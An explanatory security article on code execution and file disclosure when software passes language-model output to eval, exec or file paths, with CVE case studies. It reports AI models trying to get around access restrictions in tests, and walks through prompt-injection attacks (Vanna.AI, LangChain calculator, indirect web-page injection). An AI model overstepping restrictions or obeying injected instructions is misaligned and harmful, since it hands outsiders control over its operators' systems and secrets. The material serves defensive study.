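# Code execution and file disclosure when software acts on a language model's output

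## What happens to a model's text after it is generated

Remote code execution and arbitrary file read are two security hazards that arise when a program acts on text from a large language model. Remote code execution means that an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Arbitrary file read means that an outsider reads files that the developer never meant to expose. Web developers have dealt with both hazards for decades in forms, search boxes and download links. The hazards have come back because many calculators, data-analysis assistants, coding tools and document search products are now built on a model and run the code it writes or open the file it names.

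A large language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text. It can open a file, send an email or start another program only through the host application, the ordinary program that builds its prompts, receives its output and acts on it. The danger of a piece of output therefore depends on what the host application does with it. A command that deletes a folder does no harm when displayed in a chat window, but it deletes the folder if the host application passes it to a shell, the program that carries out operating-system commands. *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling*, government guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, treats drafting text for a person to review as safer than any use that automatically executes output, changes systems or queries databases.

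### A request to calculate 1+1

A very small request shows the whole route. The example comes from *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues of security flaws in programs of this kind.

A user asks for the result of 1+1. The host application combines this request with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and sends both to the model. The system prompt specifies the format of the reply and usually lists the available functions. In this example the format is JSON, a common notation for labelled values.

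The model returns a short piece of JSON with two labelled values, the tool name calc and the parameter 1+1. This is a tool call, meaning model output that names a function of the host application and gives its arguments. Despite the name, the model has not called the function. It has only produced text in an agreed format, which the host application could still log, discard or show to the user.

The host application reads the reply, picks out the function name and the argument, finds its own function called calc and runs it on the text "1+1". The function returns 2, which the host application passes to the user. Many products send the result back to the model, which then writes either an answer or another tool request, so whatever a tool returns can become part of the next prompt.

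The argument to calc arrives as three characters of text, which calc has to turn into a number. A developer in a hurry can pass them to an evaluator, a function that treats text as a program and runs it. Python, the language typically used for these applications, has two well-known evaluators, eval and exec. With eval, the calculator takes a single line of code and handles brackets and powers without extra work. A more careful developer can write or borrow a parser, a function that turns text into data of a fixed kind without running anything the text names. A parser for arithmetic recognises numbers and operator signs and rejects everything else. A separate piece of code then does the calculation.

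The calculator that parses its argument and the one that evaluates it as Python both return 2 for 1+1. If the argument is a line of Python code instead of a sum, the parser returns an error and the evaluator runs the code.

A file tool works the same way, except that a different function runs at the end. This function takes a path, which is the written location of a file, then opens the file and returns its contents. If a user asks for a summary of the March sales report, the model returns the name of the file tool and a path, the host application opens the file, and the text goes back to the model to summarise. No evaluator is involved, so the risk is that the function opens the wrong file.

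### Sources, sinks and injected instructions

Security analysts describe such routes in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a point where outside data enters a program, and a sink is an operation where a harmful value does damage, such as eval, a shell or a file open. A program has a flaw when data can travel from a source to a sink without an effective check. Liu and colleagues use the established term "taint-style" for such flaws. In the calculator, the source is the box where the user types. If the developer took the shortcut, the sink is the eval inside calc, and the model passes the text from the box to eval.

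Sinks can be in tools whose names don't suggest that they run code. Liu and colleagues describe a real flaw, since patched, in a popular open-source product that they do not name. In their simplified version, the product had three tools, all for searching or for checking permissions during a search. An attacker sent a chat message asking for a document search with permission checks and included an odd-looking search term. The model functioned normally, picking the right tool for the request and copying the term into the argument. Inside that tool, one branch of the code looked for a particular label in the argument, split the text at the colon and passed the remainder to eval. The researchers' demonstration ran only a harmless print command, but any other Python code could have reached eval the same way.

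In other attacks, the model itself misbehaves. Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the fault to the way a product builds its prompts. Its entry *CWE-1448* describes a model that fails to distinguish user-supplied input from the developer's directives.

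A prompt injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives an example of indirect injection in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. A user asks a tool to summarise a web page. The page contains an instruction to collect sensitive content from the conversation, and the model encodes that content and sends it to a server the attacker controls. The user, who typed nothing harmful, is the victim. Indirect injection expands the sources a defender has to consider from one text box to every document the model may read, and it is the main reason security guidance treats model output as untrusted.

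### What the running code can reach

The damage a sink allows depends on the process it runs in. A process is a running program, and the operating system attaches each one to a user account. The process can read the files, make the changes and open the network connections that the account is allowed to. The operating system checks the account's permissions but has no record of whether a request to open a file began with the developer or with a stranger's chat message.

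Code that eval runs becomes part of the host application's process, so it has the same permissions and can read the process's memory and environment variables, the named settings that a process receives when it starts. Developers often keep secrets there, such as the key the application uses to pay for the model. Liu and colleagues point out that the risk remains even when the product runs inside a container, a packaged environment that separates it from the rest of the machine. An attacker inside the container can still take the model key and run up charges for the maintainers, or reach the database and delete user records.

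MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-250, *Execution with Unnecessary Privileges*, for programs that run with more rights than they need. OWASP's older entry on this subject, *LLM02*, lists excess privileges among the conditions that make an attack worse. If the model can do things that end users are not allowed to do, an end user who steers the model can do them too.

Suppose a furniture shop puts an assistant on its website to work out delivery costs, and the assistant's calculator uses Python's eval function. A visitor enters a line of Python instead of a sum. The code lists the server's environment variables, and the assistant's reply includes the shop's key for its payment service. This is remote code execution, since the visitor ran code on the shop's server without needing a login.

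Suppose a company's staff assistant answers questions from a folder of policy documents. An employee asks for a file using a path that leads out of the folder, and the assistant returns the configuration file that holds the database password. This is an arbitrary file read, and the employee did it without running any code. Using a file path to reach outside the directory the developer intended is called path traversal.

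Remote code execution usually brings file disclosure with it, because code inside a process can normally read any file that the process can read. A file tool that discloses too much does not by itself run code, though a password in one of the disclosed files may allow further access.

The word "outsider" matters in both definitions. When a programmer asks a coding assistant on her own laptop to run a script, she intends the code to run. The same feature becomes a vulnerability when someone else chooses the code, such as someone who wrote a web page that the assistant reads during the task. Liu and colleagues also count local attackers, who have access to the device and use a highly privileged assistant to gain rights they lack. These attacks aren't remote, but they involve the same sink and need the same repair.

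### The standard names

OWASP's lists of risks for applications built on language models have covered both hazards in a single category, called *Insecure Output Handling* (LLM02) in the earlier list and *Improper Output Handling* (LLM05:2025) in the 2025 list. Both lists define it as too little validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. OWASP reasons that, because prompt input can control the output, such an application in effect gives its users indirect access to additional functionality.

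The examples in the 2025 entry include output that goes straight into a shell, exec or eval, which results in remote code execution, and output that a program uses to build file paths, which can allow path traversal. The file-path example was new; the examples in OWASP's earlier entry covered only code on the server and scripts in the browser. Both versions put inaccurate output, such as a calculator answering 3 to the request above, in a different category, *Overreliance*.

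In the 2026 edition of its list, dated August 3, 2026, OWASP (2026) moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth, the last. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote among practitioners made up 75% of the ranking's weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest, the first time OWASP had used incident data for this list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security vendor, reports that the entry, now numbered LLM10:2026, was expanded to include terminals and code editors that act on control sequences hidden in text, and display software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in the output.

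Invicti attributes output handling's fall in the ranking to the growing urgency of other risks on the list. That is plausible, but the ranking cannot confirm or refute it. All five categories that ranked below output handling in 2025 now rank above it, which would happen whether output flaws had become rarer or the other risks had grown faster.

The 2026 edition covers the model only as a component of an application. The project leads told Help Net Security that once the model has tools to call, memory between sessions and consequences that follow from its output, the risk belongs to a separate list, the OWASP Agentic Top 10. The request to calculate 1+1 already involves a tool, so a reader who wants OWASP's full guidance on an eval inside calc needs both lists.

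OWASP's categories describe risks. For the underlying programming mistakes the usual reference is MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration or CWE, and three of its entries matter most here:

- CWE-94, code injection: a product builds code from input that an outsider can influence, and fails to neutralise the parts that could change what the code does.
- CWE-95, eval injection: the narrower case in which the input reaches a call such as eval with its code syntax intact.
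- CWE-22, path traversal: a product builds a file path from outside input, and the path can resolve to a place outside the intended directory.

None of the three is unique to AI. In April 2026 MITRE added a view to the catalogue, CWE-1448, that gathers 17 weaknesses relevant to AI products. Only four of them are specific to AI. The other 13, including code injection, eval injection and path traversal, occur in all kinds of software, and MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such ordinary mistakes.

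A CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, while a CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one known vulnerability in a product or group of products. A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-62453, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and the Visual Studio Code editor. Many CVE records also carry a CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can work over the network, needs no account or can do extensive damage to data or service. It measures only severity, so a flaw in a program with a dozen users can still score 9.8.

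Analysts do not classify these flaws consistently. MITRE's catalogue has a dedicated entry, CWE-1426 (*Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*), but MITRE discourages its use for real vulnerabilities and recommends CWE-94 where model output goes directly into a component that executes code. GCVE's page of the same name, in a public vulnerability database, still lists three CVE records under CWE-1426, including the Copilot flaw. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's output-handling category with two other classes, CWE-116 (faulty encoding or escaping of output) and CWE-502 (unsafe reconstruction of stored objects). A search under a single CWE number will therefore miss some of these flaws.

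## Why model output has to be treated as untrusted input

Web developers learn early to check whatever a stranger types into a form before the program acts on it. Text from a model can seem safer, because the developer chose the model and wrote its instructions. The argument for treating the two alike has three premises:

1. Someone other than the operator (the person or company running the host application) can influence the output.
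2. The host application cannot reliably tell influenced output from the rest.
3. The operation that receives the output runs with the host application's authority.

If all three premises are true, a stranger can steer a powerful operation and nothing reliably prevents it. The output then deserves no more trust than the stranger's own input, even if nearly all of the output is harmless, because the host application cannot identify the harmful part. However, each premise faces a serious objection, and in some applications one of them is false.

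### Staff-only systems

Many companies allow only their own employees to use an assistant, but outsiders can still influence its output. The model reads documents as well as what employees type, and outsiders write many of those documents, including job applications, supplier invoices, customer complaints and web pages.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing report published with the model, describes an indirect injection of this kind. An employee asks an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls, to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction. The attacker needs no account and doesn't need to know which company will be the victim, since a hidden instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page.

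People can also influence the output without making the model misbehave, as when the search term reached eval in Liu and colleagues' example. Nearly every product gives its users some influence over the output, because a model whose output didn't depend on what people asked would be useless.

### Instructions in the prompt

The host application has to tell safe output from unsafe output because the model may not always obey a system prompt that tells it to write only safe code. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) documents an example in Vanna.AI, where instructions in a prompt failed to control what reached `exec`.

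Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. A model turns the question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the library runs the query. Researchers at JFrog, which sells security tools, found a flaw in the feature that charts the results, and it was more serious than the database tampering they had expected to find.

The library relied on the model to write the code for these charts. After running the query, it sent the model a second prompt with the user's question, the SQL from the first step and a description of the columns in the result. The prompt asked for Python code to draw the chart, with no explanations. The library extracted the code from the reply and passed it to exec. It did this unless a developer switched the charts off.

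The researchers began with a crude attack. They typed that all previous instructions were a joke and asked the model to laugh. The model ignored its earlier instructions and laughed. The attack went no further, because the library tried to run the laughter as SQL and the database's parser rejected it as a syntax error.

To get past the database, the researchers needed valid SQL that also carried an instruction in English. A SQL query can return fixed text, so they asked for one that returned the instruction. The database accepted the query, and the library then copied it into the chart prompt. The model followed the instruction and put the researchers' line of Python at the top of its chart code. When exec ran the code, that line listed the files in the current directory, but it could have been any other Python code.

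JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), the formal advisory, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-5565, with a severity score of 8.1. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, also states that an attack requires an application to pass outside input to the library's "ask" function with charts left on. A second researcher, Tong Liu, found the flaw independently through a bug bounty platform. The maintainer responded with a guide for developers on hardening their installations.

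Vanna's prompts mostly specified a format and never explicitly forbade harmful code, so the case does not test whether an explicit ban would have stopped the attack. But a ban would have been one more sentence in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and JFrog explains that a model receives the developer's rules and the user's words as the same kind of input, with no separate channel for instructions. A ban would also have to define harmful code. Listing a directory is normal in a backup script, and it was dangerous here only because an outsider had chosen the code and a server was running it.

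Checking the reply's format would not have helped either. The attack left the requested chart code in place and added a line above it, so the reply was still valid Python. Nothing in the text showed which line the attacker had added.

### Newer models

The Vanna.AI attack dates from 2024, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions. Their published results show large improvements.

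Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark built with two government institutes, other model developers and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark reuses 1,130 attacks from a competition in which participants tried to make models cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or compromising a system, in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. These attacks were chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

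Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust of these models, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the competitors' public services may have included some.

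Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, so it also tests with attackers that adapt. In the coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with 7.03% and 23 scenarios for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then added filters called probes that inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it, which reduced the figures for Opus 5 to 0.18% and four scenarios.

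The attacker could practise on the exact scenarios, which outsiders seldom can, so in that respect this test is harsher than real life. It is also gentler in one respect, because the attacker had practised against earlier models and not against Opus 5.

The most impressive result is in web browsing, where Anthropic ran 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder covered the result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios (at 95% confidence).

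The safeguards in that test include a classifier that blocks the model's tool calls if they look dangerous. This is the best evidence against the second premise, because a program did catch bad output. It is also an example of the practice the argument recommends, since Anthropic's product checks the model's tool calls before running them. A developer who passes a model's output straight to eval without safeguards does not have that check.

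OpenAI reports similar progress in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan ran 1,810 curated attacks against a version of Astra with safeguards on and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 20.0% in Anthropic's tests came from a different set of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

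These results date from July and September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November, and those may be more robust still. But attackers improve too. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it uses to train its models to resist attacks. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In an earlier post about its browser, Atlas, OpenAI observed that such an attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models do.

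An attacker can also exploit software whose model resists prompt injection. Injection tests measure whether a model follows instructions it should ignore. A model that copies a user's search term into a tool's argument hasn't followed any such instruction, so even a perfect score would not make it safe to pass that argument to eval.

### What a small failure rate means

When software passes a model's output to a code evaluator, a filter that misses one malicious output in a hundred is not good enough, because a single miss can expose every secret the process can read, and an attacker can usually try again. The same miss rate is good for a spam filter, since a stray advertisement only wastes a few seconds.

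If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1% (p = 0.01), the chance is about 63% after 100 attempts. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at about the 300th. At GPT-6 Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21%, the chance is 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000.

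Attempts are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the next, which is rarely true in practice. If a model resists an attack because of how a particular application is set up, it will probably resist the next hundred attempts as well. The table compares the formula with published results, using Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and two sets of figures for older models, one from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one from the technology news site VentureBeat. All five rows give the chance of at least one success.

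| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
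| Claude Opus 5, screen control, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, because successful attacks cluster. In the last test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one application. Most developers would be safer than the average suggests and a few would be much less safe, but they can't easily tell which group they are in.

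When an attack's successes cluster on a few targets, a single target is better protected than the group as a whole. Suppose 100 companies run similar assistants, and a certain attack always works on one of them and never on the others. An attacker who picks one company at random and tries 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries every company once is certain to succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases. Someone who puts an injection on a public web page is like the second attacker, because many different agents may read it.

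Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The 63% is an illustration of how quickly small risks add up, and the true figure for a given application could be far lower or higher.

### Authority, and harm without an attacker

Developers can do more to change the third premise than the others. They can run generated code in a sandbox, a separate environment with fewer permissions than the host application. This doesn't make the output more trustworthy, but it reduces the harm from trusting it wrongly. A stranger who gets code into a sandbox with no secrets and no network connection gains little.

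Limits of this kind also help when nobody is attacking, because they apply to the output whatever caused it. A model asked to clear out old drafts can misread the request and return a path to the wrong folder, and a host application that deletes whatever the path names will delete the wrong files. Models also sometimes do more than they were asked. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a restriction, such as an access-denied error, in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. Those tests ran without the usual safeguards and mostly in low-stakes situations.

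### Where the argument weakens

Suppose an analyst asks a model for a script to rename her holiday photographs. She reads all twelve lines, understands them, and chooses to run the script on her own laptop with her own permissions. If the model saw only her request, no stranger had a chance to influence the code. The remaining risk is that she and the model both missed a mistake, much as with a script from a colleague.

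If the model consulted a web forum while writing the script, however, a stranger may have contributed to it. Her only defence is then to read the script, and that defence weakens as scripts get longer or approval requests become more frequent. Reading the model's account of its work does not replace reading the code. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition that tested whether attackers could take over an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once.

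The argument is weaker for an application that only displays text. JFrog calls an injection "isolated" when the model has no connection to anything that can act, and "integrated" when its output leads to commands or decisions. An isolated injection can still mislead the reader, and a carelessly written web page may run a script hidden in the text, but the server doesn't execute anything.

The clearest exception is a calculator that a programmer writes for her own use. It passes the model's output to eval, but only she types into it, so an attacker cannot supply input, and she can already run any code on that machine. If she puts the calculator on a website or lets it read figures from incoming email, an attacker can supply input, even if the calculator itself is unchanged.

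## How eval turns model output into running code

Python's eval function takes a string (a piece of text) and runs it as Python code. According to Real Python's tutorial *Python's eval()*, Python first parses the string, then compiles it, evaluates it and returns the result.

Parsing the string "1+1" produces a small tree with an addition at the top and a number on each side. If the string isn't valid Python, parsing fails with a syntax error. Otherwise Python compiles the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the interpreter carries out. The interpreter does the addition, and eval returns 2. The developer's own program goes through the same parsing and compiling, and the interpreter runs both sets of bytecode in the same way.

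Python's exec function runs whole programs, including imports, loops and new functions, while eval accepts only a single expression. Because exec returns nothing, the host application has to collect any result another way, for example from a variable that the code has set. Python parses the entire string before running any of it, so a syntax error on the last line of a reply prevents all of the code from running. This offers little protection, because models write valid Python easily.

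### What the string can use

Python can evaluate a string such as "price * 2" only if price is defined. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page, when a developer passes eval only a string, the string runs with the names available where eval is called. These include the variables of the surrounding function and its file. In a shop's assistant, one of these variables could be an open connection to the customer database.

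A developer can give eval a dictionary, a table of names and values, to set which names the string may use. If the dictionary has no entry for Python's built-in functions, Python adds one before it parses the string, so even with an empty dictionary the string can use open, which can read and write files. Some developers override that entry, but the documentation warns that this "is not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach every built-in function.

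The dictionary passed to eval also doesn't change the process's permissions. *Dynamic code*, part of OpenMV's programming manual, warns that text passed to eval can delete every file on the device.

Checking the result of eval comes too late to stop harmful code, because the code has already run. A calculator might confirm that eval returned a number before showing it to the user, but code that copies a password file and then returns 2 would pass that check.

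### Why an expression is enough

An expression is a piece of code that produces a value, such as 1+1 or a variable name. Imports, assignments and while loops are statements, and eval rejects them as syntax errors. This restriction does not make eval a safe, cut-down version of exec, though a developer might conclude that it does because most programs consist largely of statements.

The conclusion is wrong because an expression can call functions. The definition Real Python quotes from Python's manual lists function calls among the elements of an expression. A function can do anything else before it returns a value, and a single call can open a file or start another program. An expression that reaches exec, which is itself a function, can bypass the restriction by passing it a string of statements.

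A call to a built-in function was enough to exploit the document-search flaw that Liu and colleagues describe. The search term in their demonstration ended in print(1), and the tool passed that part to eval. Python parsed it as a function call, found print among the built-in functions and ran it. The number 1 appeared in the server's output, which showed that the attacker's code had run. The search had no result to return because print returns no value.

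A developer reviewing the product's chat code would not have seen the eval call, which was inside one of the tools. The chat code looked up whichever tool the model had named and called its run method, which every tool had. Before calling eval, the tool checked its argument for a label, but it used the label only to choose a branch of the code and never checked the text after it.

In May 2024 a GitHub user, DanielRuf (2024), reported after reading an article about code injection and generative AI that the Python manual's entries for eval and exec contained no security warning. Both entries now warn that the function executes arbitrary code and that untrusted input will lead to vulnerabilities. Running eval or exec on model output is still common in AI products. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which examines such systems for weaknesses before release, describes it as one of the most serious problems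 it keeps finding.

### LangChain's calculator

LangChain, a widely used Python library for building applications on language models, offered a ready-made calculator called LLMMathChain. Models of the time often got long sums wrong, so the chain asked the model to turn the user's question into Python code, then ran the code and reported the result. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, the function that processed the model's reply called exec.

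The chain was designed to run generated code, and for non-malicious questions this gave better answers than the model alone. But Python can do far more than arithmetic, and the chain did not effectively limit what the code could do to arithmetic.

An attacker needed to influence only the question. *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023), an advisory from the security company Snyk, demonstrates this with an agent whose only tool is a calculator built on LLMMathChain. The message tells the agent to use the calculator but asks for the environment variable that holds the application's OpenAI key instead of a sum. The agent's model first selects the calculator and writes a question for it, and the chain then has the model turn that question into Python.

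Besides reading the key, the code could read files and start other programs. An attacker could receive a stolen secret as the answer to an arithmetic problem, without the code connecting to the attacker's own server.

The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), lists LangChain versions through 0.0.131 as affected. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.8, assuming an attacker who works over the network and needs no account. That assumption fits a public chatbot but not a script that an analyst runs on her own laptop.

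When CISA assessed the flaw in February 2025, it recorded no known exploitation. Snyk's page gives the same severity and shows an EPSS forecast of a 0.19% chance of exploitation over the following 30 days.

The official record and Snyk differ on which releases are safe. Snyk advises upgrading to 0.0.142 or later, so it also treats releases 0.0.132 to 0.0.141 as vulnerable. Someone who relied only on the official record could have stopped upgrading too early.

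NVIDIA's team also tested prompt injection against three LangChain plug-ins. Depending on the plug-in, it led to remote code execution (in older versions), unauthorised database queries, or requests that the server sent on the attacker's behalf.

### The replacement for exec

LangChain's developers replaced exec with numexpr, a library for fast calculations on numbers and arrays. The model now wrote a numerical expression instead of a Python program, and numexpr's evaluate function computed the result. This seemed like the right fix because evaluating a numerical expression should not require opening files.

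The calculator had replaced its direct call to exec with numexpr's evaluate function, which used Python's eval internally. In July 2023 researchers found that an attacker could run code through evaluate, and the flaw became CVE-2023-39631. *CVE-2023-39631*, a page from the cloud security company Wiz, explains that evaluate did not properly sanitise its input before passing it on.

Vulnerability databases differ on whether this flaw belongs to LangChain or numexpr. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) attributes it to LangChain and lists release 0.0.308 as the fix. CIRCL's *PYSEC-2023-163* instead lists versions of numexpr, up to 2.8.4. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) files the flaw under numexpr but names the LangChain release as the patch, and notes that numexpr is an optional component for LangChain.

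Because numexpr is now optional, applications that don't use the calculator no longer have to install it. An application that keeps the calculator still passes model output to numexpr's `evaluate` function, so its safety depends on its version of numexpr. A team that checked only its LangChain version could believe it had fixed the flaw while still running an old copy of numexpr.

### Other functions that call eval

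LangChain added another calculator, LLMSymbolicMathChain, on October 5, 2023, about five weeks after the databases published the numexpr flaw. It was for algebra and belonged to a separate package of experimental features. It passed text to the sympify function in SymPy, a Python library that can rearrange and solve formulas.

SymPy's sympify function uses eval to convert text to a formula. An older edition of SymPy's manual, SymPy's *Parsing input*, shows that the library rewrites the text as Python code and then evaluates that code. This saves SymPy's developers from writing their own parser, and it works well when a mathematician types the formula. SymPy's source code includes a warning to developers not to use sympify on unsanitised input.

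In September 2024 the new calculator received its own vulnerability number, CVE-2024-46946. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) rates the vulnerability 9.8 in severity and, as of May 2026, listed no fixed version.

Tools other than calculators also pass model output to eval. Langroid, another Python framework for applications built on language models, has an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. The agent writes a query plan made up of labelled fields, one of which can hold a calculation to perform on the retrieved documents. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) reports that Langroid passed the contents of this field to the eval function of pandas, a popular library for working with tables. An attacker who influenced the plan could run commands on the host machine. A correctly structured plan could still carry harmful code, because one of its fields was meant to contain code.

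A second Langroid agent, which answers questions about tables, had the same weakness. Averlon's *CVE-2025-46724* rates the severity of that flaw at 9.8. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) rates the document agent's flaw at 8.1 on a newer version of the scale.

Langroid's fix, in version 0.53.15, kept the calculation feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes new warnings in the documentation and a default filter against the most common attacks. The filter makes known attacks harder, but the feature's safety now depends on how well the filter blocks new ones.

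Another LangChain component, VectorSQLDatabaseChain, let users question a database in ordinary language. It tried to call eval on every value it retrieved from the database. The security company Tenable reports this flaw as CVE-2024-21513, affecting langchain-experimental from version 0.0.15 until the fix in 0.0.21.

According to Tenable, the attacker has to control the prompt. The attack on Vanna.AI showed that a SQL query can return fixed text, so an attacker could ask a question that produces a query returning Python code. A value that a stranger had stored earlier, such as the name in a sign-up form, would also have reached eval if a query retrieved it. Tenable notes that a legitimate user gains no new access to the database from this flaw, because the application already lets that user query it. The attacker gains access to the underlying operating system, including its files and network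 connections.

### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

CVE-2026-26030 is a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. One of the framework's search filters also used eval, behind checks that its developers had written to prevent code execution. Microsoft (2026) explains the flaw using a small agent that finds hotels.

When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with Paris as the city. The tool first discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by vector similarity, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The flaw was in the first step, where the framework wrote a line of Python comparing each hotel's city with 'Paris' and passed it to eval.

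The framework inserted the city between quotation marks without escaping or checking it, so an ordinary name could break the filter. The apostrophe in L'Aquila, an Italian city, would end the quoted text after the L, and Python would try to read the rest of the name as code, causing a syntax error. An attacker can choose a value in which the text after the apostrophe is valid Python.

The developers had anticipated this. Before calling eval, the framework checked that the line was a lambda expression, a small function written as a single expression. It also searched the line for dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three defenses. They put their code inside a valid lambda expression, so it passed the first check. With a single prompt, they started the Windows calculator on the machine that ran the agent, and they could have started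 any other program the same way.

For the attack to work, the attacker had to be able to influence the agent's input, and the agent had to use the search tool with Semantic Kernel's in-memory store in its default configuration. Microsoft does not attribute the vulnerability to the model, which correctly turned a request into a tool call. It advises developers to treat every tool parameter that a model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

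The official record, the CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), covers Semantic Kernel's Python versions before 1.39.4 and gives a severity of 10. *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, gives 9.9 for the same set of ratings. The standard formula produces 9.9 from those ratings, but the difference has no practical importance.

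In version 1.39.4 the developers kept the filter but allowed only listed functions and listed kinds of Python syntax, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic. The line can refer by name only to the record it is testing, and another check blocks attributes that could lead to other parts of Python. The vulnerability record also suggests that anyone who cannot upgrade avoid using the in-memory store in production.

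Someone may have used the flaw before the upgrade, so Microsoft recommends examining the whole period during which the vulnerable version was installed. The most useful evidence is on the host machine, such as an agent's process that suddenly opened a command shell or an unexpected network connection. If an investigator finds such signs, the passwords and keys the agent could access need to be replaced. Python raises an audit event when eval or exec runs code, and a host application can log these events to help with future investigations.

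### Flaws that involve no model output

Many vulnerabilities in AI software allow remote code execution without any text from a model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit only if a language model acts.

A model can contribute to a vulnerability in several ways. In LLMMathChain, it wrote the harmful code. In other cases, it chooses a tool or fills in the tool's arguments. The program that reads the model's reply can also handle the text unsafely, as the tool-call parser did in vLLM, which is software for running models. Ma and colleagues identified 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. In the largest group, with 20 vulnerabilities, the host application executed generated code or expressions.

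Unsafe loading of model files falls outside this group. Some file formats let the loading program rebuild stored objects in a way that can run code. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for working with models, where a specially made model file could run code while the library was loading it. The model had not yet received a prompt or produced any output, so handling its output more safely could not have prevented the attack.

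AI products also have ordinary web flaws that don't depend on AI. In Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with models, attackers could write files to locations they chose by sending the server a normal request (CVE-2024-7034). In LiteLLM, which connects applications to different model providers, an attacker could set a parameter to make the server send requests elsewhere (CVE-2024-6587).

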